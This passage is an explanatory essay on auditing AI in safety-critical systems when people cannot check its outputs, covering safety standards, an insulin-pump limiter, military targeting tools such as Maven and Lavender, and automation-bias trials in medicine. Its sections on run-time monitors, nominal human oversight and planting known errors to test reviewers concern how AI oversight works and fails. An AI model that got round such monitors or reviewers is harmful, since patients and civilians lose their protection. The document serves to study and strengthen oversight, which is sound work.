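# Auditing AI in safety-critical systems when people cannot check its outputs

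## What a safety audit examines and when a person can check an AI output

In a safety audit, people independent of a system's builders examine whether the evidence supports the builders' claims about its safety. Auditors have long examined safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause other severe damage, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft controls. Hospitals, carmakers and armed forces now put artificial intelligence (AI) into such systems, which makes auditing difficult because often nobody can tell whether the AI's output is wrong in a given case.

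When a model draws its conclusion from thousands of data points, a person cannot realistically sift through them to check whether the output is wrong, according to Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf, who previously led safety audits of AI-powered systems, told *MIT Technology Review* in April 2025 that "'human in the loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation," referring to a person who approves or can stop what a machine does. The article dealt with the US military's use of chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis, according to *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

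### Overseeing outputs and auditing the system

Khlaaf was talking about the person at the screen, who carries out human oversight by watching a system in use with the power to correct, override or stop it. With a medical system, for example, the overseer has to decide whether to act on a particular recommendation for a particular patient. An auditor wants to know how often the system's recommendations are wrong, what harm follows when they are, and whether the overseer would notice. Auditors usually do this work before the system goes into service and again after changes.

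Terms for human supervision of AI are not settled. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and use "oversight" mostly for later review and for governance. By their definition, a doctor who approves each dose in real time exercises control. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the US Department of Defense to stop evaluating AI by whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop, and to ask instead how and to what extent people keep control of the process.

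An auditor has reason to ask that question, because a person may be in the loop for reasons other than catching errors. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists such roles, drawn from the work of legal scholars, including bearing responsibility, slowing a process down and being a "warm body". Someone can fill any of these roles without spotting a wrong output.

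An overseer's inability to check outputs matters to an auditor because builders commonly count the overseer as a safeguard. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, observe that human oversight has so far been assumed to be a central means of reducing risk when tasks such as diagnosis and driving are partially automated. If the overseer cannot recognise a wrong output, an auditor who accepts this safeguard has approved one that does not work. Auditors cannot simply check the outputs themselves, since they would need the correct answers too. Manheim and Homewood point out that reviewing logs of past decisions helps only if the reviewers can recognise the mistakes in them.

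### The steps of a conventional audit

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, splits what people usually call a safety audit into two activities. A "functional safety audit" examines whether the builders' safety procedures suit their purpose and whether people follow them. A "functional safety assessment" judges from evidence whether the system achieves the safety required of it. Both are mandatory, and people often confuse them, according to *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from the 61508 Association, a UK membership body.

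An audit of the control system for a chemical tank that can overflow begins by defining the audit's scope and the system's intended use, including what the system consists of, which liquid it handles, and in what surroundings. The audit also needs a claim to test, such as that the liquid stays below the rim during filling. In *Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, a comment to a US telecommunications agency, Khlaaf argues that auditors should test verifiable claims like this one and treat benchmark scores as evidence for a claim at most. A benchmark may be irrelevant to the claim.

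The audit next examines hazards. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, here an open inlet valve on a full tank. Risk combines the probability that the hazard leads to harm with the severity of that harm. A US military standard that Khlaaf draws on has four grades of severity and five of frequency, so a hazard coded 2B is "critical" and "probable". Somebody then has to decide which risks are tolerable. Safety-critical industries commonly require builders to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For AI, Khlaaf wants legislatures and regulators to help set the threshold, because otherwise the builders' own threshold applies by default.

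Where a risk is too high, the builders write a safety requirement. For example, a second sensor must close the valve within five seconds of the liquid reaching a mark, and may fail at most once in every hundred times the plant needs it. Engineers grade such reliability targets by safety integrity level (SIL). The auditor traces each hazard to a requirement and looks for gaps. Assessors often find that a specification omits how fast a safety function must respond, or what it should do when it detects a fault in itself. The 61508 Association attributes almost half of past serious incidents to errors in specification.

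The auditor only then examines the evidence that the system meets its requirements. The project team appoints a contact to collect the records for each item on a checklist, and the auditor reviews these records clause by clause and notes what needs explaining. For each item, the software checklist from The 61508 Association (2023) lists the relevant clauses of the standard, the supporting documents and the assessor's comments.

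In many industries the builders assemble all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters. Under this approach the regulator sets goals and the builders show how they meet them. The approach has critics, and even Habli and colleagues, who favour it, concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that the exercise can decay into paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan highlighted that danger.

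A safety case therefore needs independent challenge, but the degree of independence can vary. Under IEC 61508, the minimum rises with the SIL, from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation, as a table in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows. According to Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, the "independent organisation" may belong to the same company if its management and resources are separate. In American aviation, the regulator often delegates software reviews to authorised engineers who work with or for the developer. Legislators who write audit rules for AI must also decide how independent auditors should be. Independence is of little use without expertise, however. The 61508 Association advises that the most serious failings tend to lie in areas the project has not addressed at all, and an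 assessor needs broad experience to see what is missing.

The audit ends in findings and a recommendation to accept the system, accept it with qualifications or reject it. Under DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, the final review follows up by checking that the developer has resolved every finding from the earlier reviews, according to Rapita Systems, a vendor in the field. For process plants, the guidance on IEC 61511, a companion to IEC 61508, adds further assessments once operators have gained experience with the system and whenever somebody modifies it. Retraining an AI system's model should count as a modification.

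### Systematic faults and process evidence

Much of what auditors read is about how people built the system, because software fails differently from physical parts. Valves wear out, and engineers can run a thousand of them, count the failures and calculate the mean time between failures. A software fault is systematic, which means that it is part of the design and every copy of the program fails in the same way when the triggering conditions recur. Khlaaf gives the example of two threads of a program that wrongly access a shared variable at the same moment. Fixing such a fault requires changing the design, since a fresh copy of the program would contain the same fault. These failures can look random because the triggering conditions occur irregularly, but a failure rate measured under one pattern of use may be a poor guide to the rate under another.

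Standards for safety-critical software therefore rely heavily on process evidence, which covers how a system was built, tested and managed, not how it behaves. Developers must use more rigorous techniques at higher SILs.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), an order for applying DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, describes four reviews, which a project may combine or supplement. In the first, reviewers judge whether following the developer's plans would satisfy the objectives. In the second, typically held once at least half of the requirements, design and code is complete, they trace the system's requirements through two levels of software requirements to the source code. The third, also held at about the halfway mark, covers testing, including whether the tests exercise the requirements and the structure of the code. The fourth covers the finished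 product. For every objective the developer has not met, the reviewers must record what the developer did and why it fell short, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct the finding later.

Good process makes faults less likely but doesn't prove there are none, so regulators reserve judgement. Britain's Health and Safety Executive worked on the software guidance of The 61508 Association (2023), but its inspectors can still decide that an assessment under the scheme is not enough evidence that software is safe.

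Machine learning weakens the inference further, so a clean record of how a team trained a model supports only a modest conclusion about what the model will do. Khlaaf writes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement behind it, but the numerical weights of a neural network do not correspond to particular requirements. She also judged in 2023 that many established ways of gaining confidence in software, including formal verification (mathematical proof about a program's behaviour) and comprehensive testing, either did not transfer to such models or had equivalents that were still being developed. Careful engineering is still worthwhile for the ordinary software around the model. Khlaaf cites research on a coding error in which a "not a number" value caused uncontrolled acceleration.

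### Why good intentions and general tests are not enough

Khlaaf also objects to AI developers calling a system safe once it does what its designers want. "Value alignment", as AI researchers use the term, means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She argues that in engineering terms this is a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do to meet somebody's needs. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, including harm it does while working as its designers intended. In her driving example, preventing collisions is a safety requirement, separate from the requirement for what the car should do.

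Khlaaf argues that developers would need a risk assessment even for a properly aligned system, because well-intentioned specifications produce hazards in conventional systems too. This is her answer to the objection a defender of alignment could raise, that such a system would be safe because avoiding harm is a human value. She seems to be right, at least about auditing, because an auditor who measures a system only against its designers' intentions cannot find harms the designers never considered.

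The second part of her framework is the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in bad weather. Khlaaf extends it to AI in general, describing a system's setting by its application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these to find hazards. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier trained on data that represent some groups poorly misses a cancer when someone uses it on non-white skin. She gives this hazard the code 2B.

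She concludes from this that a general-purpose model with no stated domain cannot be assessed for safety, because it has too many possible applications, and therefore too many risks, to work through. She notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that nobody has a standard method for certifying vehicles in general.

Habli and colleagues describe a newer line of work that examines the most capable general models apart from any particular deployment. Evaluators investigate whether a model could, for example, help someone produce a biological weapon, and whether its developers can control it. They can do this without an operational design domain, but they cannot conclude from the results that the model is safe to use in an intensive care unit, and on that point Khlaaf's argument holds. Khlaaf acknowledges that her own framework helps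 assessors find hazards but offers no method for estimating how likely each one is.

### Four conditions for checking an output

Whether an overseer or an auditor does the checking, it depends on four conditions: ground truth, access to the inputs, time and competence.

Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the system. Without it, a reviewer can judge only whether an output looks plausible, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are known for producing plausible false statements. An auditor also cannot calculate an error rate without correct answers. Even when those answers exist, showing that errors are rare takes a great many of them. If a random sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 outputs therefore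 requires about 300,000 correct answers.

Khlaaf's remark to *MIT Technology Review* is about the inputs. An analyst may be allowed to open every file behind a recommendation but in practice see only a summary. If the system has mixed up two people's records, its recommendation may follow sensibly from the wrong data, and rereading it will not expose the mistake. A summary from the same system may repeat the mistake. Separate instruments can help, as in Manheim and Homewood's example of a speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver's senses do.

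Overseers lack the time to check outputs more often than auditors do. If a proper check takes ten minutes and a system issues 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, checking them all would take 50 hours, so the overseer will skim. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, makes skimming more dangerous. An auditor can spend a week checking a sample, but this does not help the person who has to decide within seconds.

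Competence is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. Manheim and Homewood hold that an overseer generally needs to understand the system's inputs, outputs and components and how it responds to change. A person without that understanding can look at all the right data and miss an error, and may not suspect it. The 61508 Association remarks that people who take on work beyond their experience are often unaware of what they do not know. Competent staff may also find an error and keep quiet. Habli and colleagues mention workplaces where people do not feel safe to disagree with an AI's decision. Oversight then fails even though the check succeeded, so an auditor who relies on human oversight has to examine the workplace as well as the information staff see on screen.

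### An example: an AI that sets insulin doses

An AI might control an insulin pump for a person with diabetes. Every few minutes it reads a glucose sensor, accounts for meals, exercise and earlier doses, and recommends a dose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, and too little leaves blood glucose dangerously high.

Nobody can confirm that each dose from the insulin pump is the best one. Later glucose readings show what happened after that dose but not what a different dose would have done, so there is no ground truth even in hindsight. The patient also can't check a dose in time if the pump gives it at three in the morning, while they are asleep.

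An auditor can nevertheless establish something useful if the builders place a simple limiter between the AI and the pump. Let *r* be the dose that the AI recommends, *m* the most that the pump may give at once, *w* the most that it may give in any four hours, and *s* the amount it has given in the past four hours. The limiter delivers

*d* = max(0, min(*r*, *m*, *w* − *s*)).

With made-up values of 3 units for *m*, 8 for *w* and 6.5 for *s*, a far too high recommendation of 40 units still results in a dose of only 1.5. The auditor does not need to understand the AI to see that the dose cannot exceed *m*, whatever *r* is, and that the four-hour total cannot exceed *w* as long as *s* is accurate. Engineers call such a device a run-time monitor, meaning a separate, simpler device that checks a system while it operates and can block or replace its output.

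The auditor then checks how the limiter handles a "not a number" value from the AI. In most programming languages the test "is *r* greater than *m*?" is false for such a value, so a poorly written limiter could pass it to the pump. The auditor also checks whether the record of past doses survives a battery change, because if *s* goes back to zero, the patient could receive another full four-hour allowance. Two further questions are whether a software update to the AI can alter *m* or *w*, and what clinical evidence the builders used to choose them. The auditor can answer all of these questions from code, tests and records. The answers would belong in the safety case, which Khlaaf notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires from makers of infusion pumps, the class of device that includes insulin pumps.

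Two units of insulin may be within the cap and still be dangerous for a patient whose glucose is already falling. The cap also does nothing about doses that are too small, and a tighter one would withhold insulin from someone who needs more after a large meal. The auditor still depends on clinical trials to assess the quality of doses below the cap. The method also works only because a dose is a number and an overdose is a number that is too high. A diagnosis, or the identification of a person in a photograph, has no maximum to enforce. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that fixed limits suffice without human oversight only where engineers can formalise all the relevant scenarios in advance.

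## Military target recommendations and the officer who approves them

A limiter can cap an insulin dose, but no similar device can stop software from recommending the wrong person or building for attack. An armed force that uses such software relies on an officer to approve each recommendation, and an auditor has to judge how well this approval guards against such errors.

### From many sources to one recommendation

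Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for targeting, started in 2017 as a tool for searching drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, says the programme aimed to combine live feeds from drones, radar and satellites with text. Algorithms detect vehicles and people in the images, and a single display combines the feeds. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a proposed strike, assessed the available forces and gave the commander a set of options.

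Other tools rate people. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains a method called positive-unlabelled learning, which an Israeli officer described in a 2023 presentation. Developers give the software data on people the military already suspects of being militants, and it looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. Belonging to a chat group with a suspect may raise a person's score. So may repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which people in a war zone do for ordinary reasons. Officers choose the score above which someone can become a target. Because the training data include no confirmed civilians, developers can't work out from those data alone how many civilians the tool will flag.

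The approving officer may see little of this. If an earlier step matched a phone to its owner with 80% confidence, for instance, the screen may show only the owner's name.

### The reports about Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a tool in use concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Four of them said it had marked some 37,000 people. One senior officer, "B.", said that figure was the peak and depended on where the army set the threshold.

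About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. For supposed junior militants, B. said, he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said the most common mistake was that a militant had passed his phone to his son, his brother or another man, which this check could not catch. A separate check covered expected civilian deaths.

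The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and deny that it is a list of people approved for attack. They also deny using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and say that analysts must examine each target independently.

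Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge them without access to the IDF's systems. There is better evidence that some rating tool exists. In the 2023 presentation, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described machine learning "for finding new terrorists", and Human Rights Watch believes he meant Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. His description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. The interviews are still the only evidence for the 20-second reviews.

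Even if the officers' account is accurate, the sample check supported a weaker conclusion than the one the army reportedly drew. If the sample contained 300 names, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points (at 95% confidence), which is precise enough for a rough average. But that average applies only to names the army selected in the same way. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that under a broader definition of a Hamas operative the software included police and civil defence workers. The software was presumably wrong more often about people with lower scores, so an auditor would want a new sample whenever the threshold changed.

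Measured accuracy also depends on who counts as an operative. Another source said the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have recorded some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

### A language model in the US campaign against Iran

The best-documented American case comes from the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that included Anthropic's language model Claude. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude recommended targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them in near real time. About 20 people could reportedly do in hours what once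 took 2,000 analysts weeks. Maven drew on more than 150 data feeds, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If 20 people had worked on 1,000 targets for 24 hours without a break, each target would have received just under half an hour of one person's time. That is far more than 20 seconds, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so the pace alone does not prove that reviews were careless. A spokesman for US Central Command told Bloomberg that AI helps soldiers make "smarter decisions faster", but former officials told *Newsweek* that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance in the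 war, so outsiders have no official error rate to examine.

One strike from the campaign shows how a mistake can enter a target recommendation before anyone reviews it. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American cruise missile had probably hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. According to Money.bg, people familiar with the findings said the strike relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. They did not establish that Maven or Claude had chosen the school. Regardless of who or what chose it, an officer who saw those coordinates labelled as a military site would have had no reason on the screen to object. But publicly available satellite images showed that the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

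### What US policy requires of the officer

The main US rule on human judgement is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (January 2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, but it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets to a person therefore appears to fall outside it.

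In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove what he considered unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The requirement would apply to the use of AI in planning attacks, including tools like Maven. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what such judgment would look like. The word "appropriate" sets no standard that an auditor could measure,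 such as the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers have to catch.

### Why an approval is weak evidence

An officer usually judges a recommendation by evidence that the system has selected. Software that flags a man for his phone contacts can display those contacts, but it may have no record of the civil defence job that explains them. Opening all the underlying files would not solve this, for the reason Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute gave about thousands of data points. With only seconds or minutes per name, the officer can do little more than confirm that the recommendation matches the system's summary.

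The officer also may never find out who was in the building. A doctor who follows bad advice may see the patient get worse, but an officer who approves the wrong name may see only a destroyed house. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Routine use that seems to go well widens the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. B.'s account fits this pattern, since he said officers dropped their early checks once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

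They list "fictional human oversight", or oversight that exists only on paper, as a hidden risk. An organisation can keep a reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to stop a mistake. Their perspective piece does not estimate how common this is, but an auditor can check whether reviewers have all three. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender's reviewers lacked all three, because the army in effect asked officers to treat the software's decision as an order.

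### How many errors pass review

Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one. If they catch 30% of the errors, they reject 30 recommendations and approve 970, including 70 wrong ones. The error rate falls only from 10% to 7.2%.

| Share of errors caught | Names approved | Wrong names approved | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
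| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 30% | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 60% | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

The 10% average error rate does not help an officer find the wrong names, because without further information each name is equally likely to be wrong. Rejecting 100 names at random would remove, on average, 10 wrong names and 90 correct ones. The system's scores could help if low-scoring names were wrong more often, but somebody would first have to check a sample of names at each score level. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the practice by saying that the results were statistically fine even when an officer could not be sure about a particular name. That argument fails by the IDF's own standard, which requires analysts to verify each target. Human Rights Watch adds that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian.

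The approval records also can't show how good the reviewers are. The log would contain the same 30 rejections out of 1,000 if the system had made only 30 errors and the reviewers had caught every one.

The table also leaves out how many people a strike on a wrongly marked person might kill. Two of the Israeli officers said the army had at times permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender marked. The IDF deny setting such limits by category.

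### What an audit could measure instead

An auditor could have new analysts re-examine a random sample of recommendations from the raw intelligence, without seeing the system's score or the officer's decision. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 400 names would estimate it to within about 3 percentage points. The sample should include enough low-scoring names to estimate their error rate separately.

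The analysts need security clearances and access to protected sources, so they will probably come from the same military, which weakens their independence. Missing ground truth is the harder problem, because the analysts have no certain answer against which to check their own judgements. If 40 of the 100 errors come from a phone register that the analysts also trust, they will find only the other 60 at best and report an error rate of at most 6%. They should therefore check some names against a source that the system did not use. For buildings, this can simply mean looking at a recent satellite image, which would probably have exposed the error at Minab.

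To test the reviewers, an auditor could plant known errors in their ordinary queue and count how many they reject. Airport security managers similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A planted case might involve a man who bought a militant's old phone, or a building whose military occupants left years ago. Missing ground truth is much less of a problem for this test, because the auditor knows that the planted cases are wrong.

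The result can also reveal something about the real errors. If reviewers reject 30 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate *c* is about 0.3, with a 95% range of roughly 0.22 to 0.40. If they also correctly reject *k* real recommendations, the number of real errors in the queue is roughly

*E* = *k* / *c*.

With *k* = 30, this gives 100 errors, of which 70 passed. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch only 15% of the real errors, the same 30 rejections imply 200 errors, of which 170 passed. Auditors cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. They also need to include correct cases in the test to detect reviewers who simply reject more of everything.

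Somebody also has to make sure an approved planted case never leads to a strike. Fictional people and addresses are safer than altered real records, though reviewers may recognise them as fake. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to write realistic cases. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care than usual. The military could also classify a poor result.

Investigations after strikes come closest to the truth, but they often start only when someone outside the military complains. Shabibi reconstructs a case from 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that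 they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by Katrina Manson. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided is still classified, so outside investigators cannot list the AI-aided strikes or calculate an error rate.

The IDF say they investigate "exceptional incidents". A random sample of strikes would be more informative, because strikes that leave no surviving witnesses may never be noticed as exceptional. Investigators may still be unable to reach the site or identify the dead, and if they check a man's status against the database that marked him as a target, they will repeat its mistakes. An audit should report such cases as unresolved and not count them as correct.

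### The comparison with unaided analysts

Defenders of these tools reply that people also choose wrong targets without software. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair point, since grief and exhaustion affect judgement, and an auditor who counts only the software's errors cannot tell whether removing it would save lives.

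The available comparisons do not establish how AI affects civilian harm. Shabibi examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. That counts against claims that Maven made strikes safer there, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes in a campaign. The same problem arises in Gaza, where the IDF also appeared to have changed the rate of civilian casualties it would accept, as Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, noted in a *Washington Post* investigation carried by the NZ Herald.

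A better test would use past cases in which captured records or later interviews have established who a person was. The auditor would randomly assign these cases to analysts with and without the software, and put both groups under realistic time pressure. Judges would grade the answers without knowing which group produced them. Cases with known answers are not typical, so the test would measure the difference between the groups better than it would measure the error rate in the field.

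The auditor would also have to count total errors, because software changes how many targets an army can pursue. Suppose that unaided analysts approve 40 names and get 8 wrong, an error rate of 20%. The aided reviewers in the earlier calculation had an error rate of only 7.2%, but they approved 970 names, so about 70 were wrong, almost nine times as many. Whether the software saved lives would depend on what the army would have done about the other 930 people without it. According to +972 Magazine's sources, in Israel's earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a lengthy check of each one.

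## Medical AI: wrong advice at the time, known outcomes later

Unlike an officer who approves a wrong target, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis often finds out later, when a biopsy contradicts it or the patient returns with symptoms that do not fit. But when accepting the diagnosis, the doctor may be no more able than the officer to recognize the error. A radiologist reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) often cannot tell whether a faint shadow is cancer, and software that rates the shadow works from the same image.

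Of the four conditions for checking an output, the clinician usually lacks ground truth, but an auditor can get it by waiting. The auditor can take old scans, look up which patients turned out to have cancer, and count how often the software and the radiologists were wrong. Researchers can also give clinicians faulty advice about old cases and see who notices. Outsiders therefore have measured error rates for people who work with medical AI, but not for military targeting.

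### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. A clinician may act on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy because software marked harmless tissue (an error of commission), or may miss a tumour because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

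The best-known experiment on acting on wrong advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

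| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. We can't tell from these figures how the same radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising their scores. The review also warns against applying the percentages to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. A real product would presumably be wrong less than 30% of the time, which would leave fewer errors to catch but perhaps also give radiologists less reason to stay alert.

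In a smaller test, false alarms from software misled inexperienced readers but had no apparent effect on very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On the scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With 30 readings per group, though, the test could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

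Errors of omission seem to be harder for experienced readers to avoid. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 people who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers knew the right answers from pathology or three years of follow-up, and deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images when readers used the tool.

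Surprisingly, readers judged healthy cases more accurately with the tool even when it had wrongly marked them. On these cases, their median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores displayed with the marks may have reassured them, since the tool marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. In an example reproduced by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a healthy woman's mammogram had marks with scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, and two did so with the tool.

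The readers always worked unaided first, so the design cannot rule out an effect of order. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they also had little practice with AI tools. Still, a fall of 32 percentage points among people with this much experience is a serious warning for any audit that counts the radiologist as a safeguard against missed cancers, because the radiologists did worst on the cases where the software had failed.

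### Training and warnings

Unlike a mark on an image, a language model's wrong diagnosis can come with fluently written reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

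Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the three cases that contained errors, the unadjusted gap across all six cases would mean a loss of about 23 points on each of those three. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

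The course did not fully protect the physicians from the AI's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course helped at all. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a hospital's statement that its staff have had AI training, unless the hospital has also tested whether they catch errors.

Warnings have done somewhat better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.

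The traffic light's colour came from the average judgement of three language models from different families, so the warning works only if at least some of them detect the error. Models that learned from similar textbooks may share a mistake, and the physician would then see a green light beside wrong advice. An auditor would want to know how often that happens, since a false green light could make a physician less careful than no light would.

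### Explanations

Developers most often propose explanations as the remedy. In principle, a doctor who sees the reasons for a diagnosis can find flaws in them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The lay participants looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI model also judged each photograph and got two of the 12 wrong. Some participants saw only the model's answer and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

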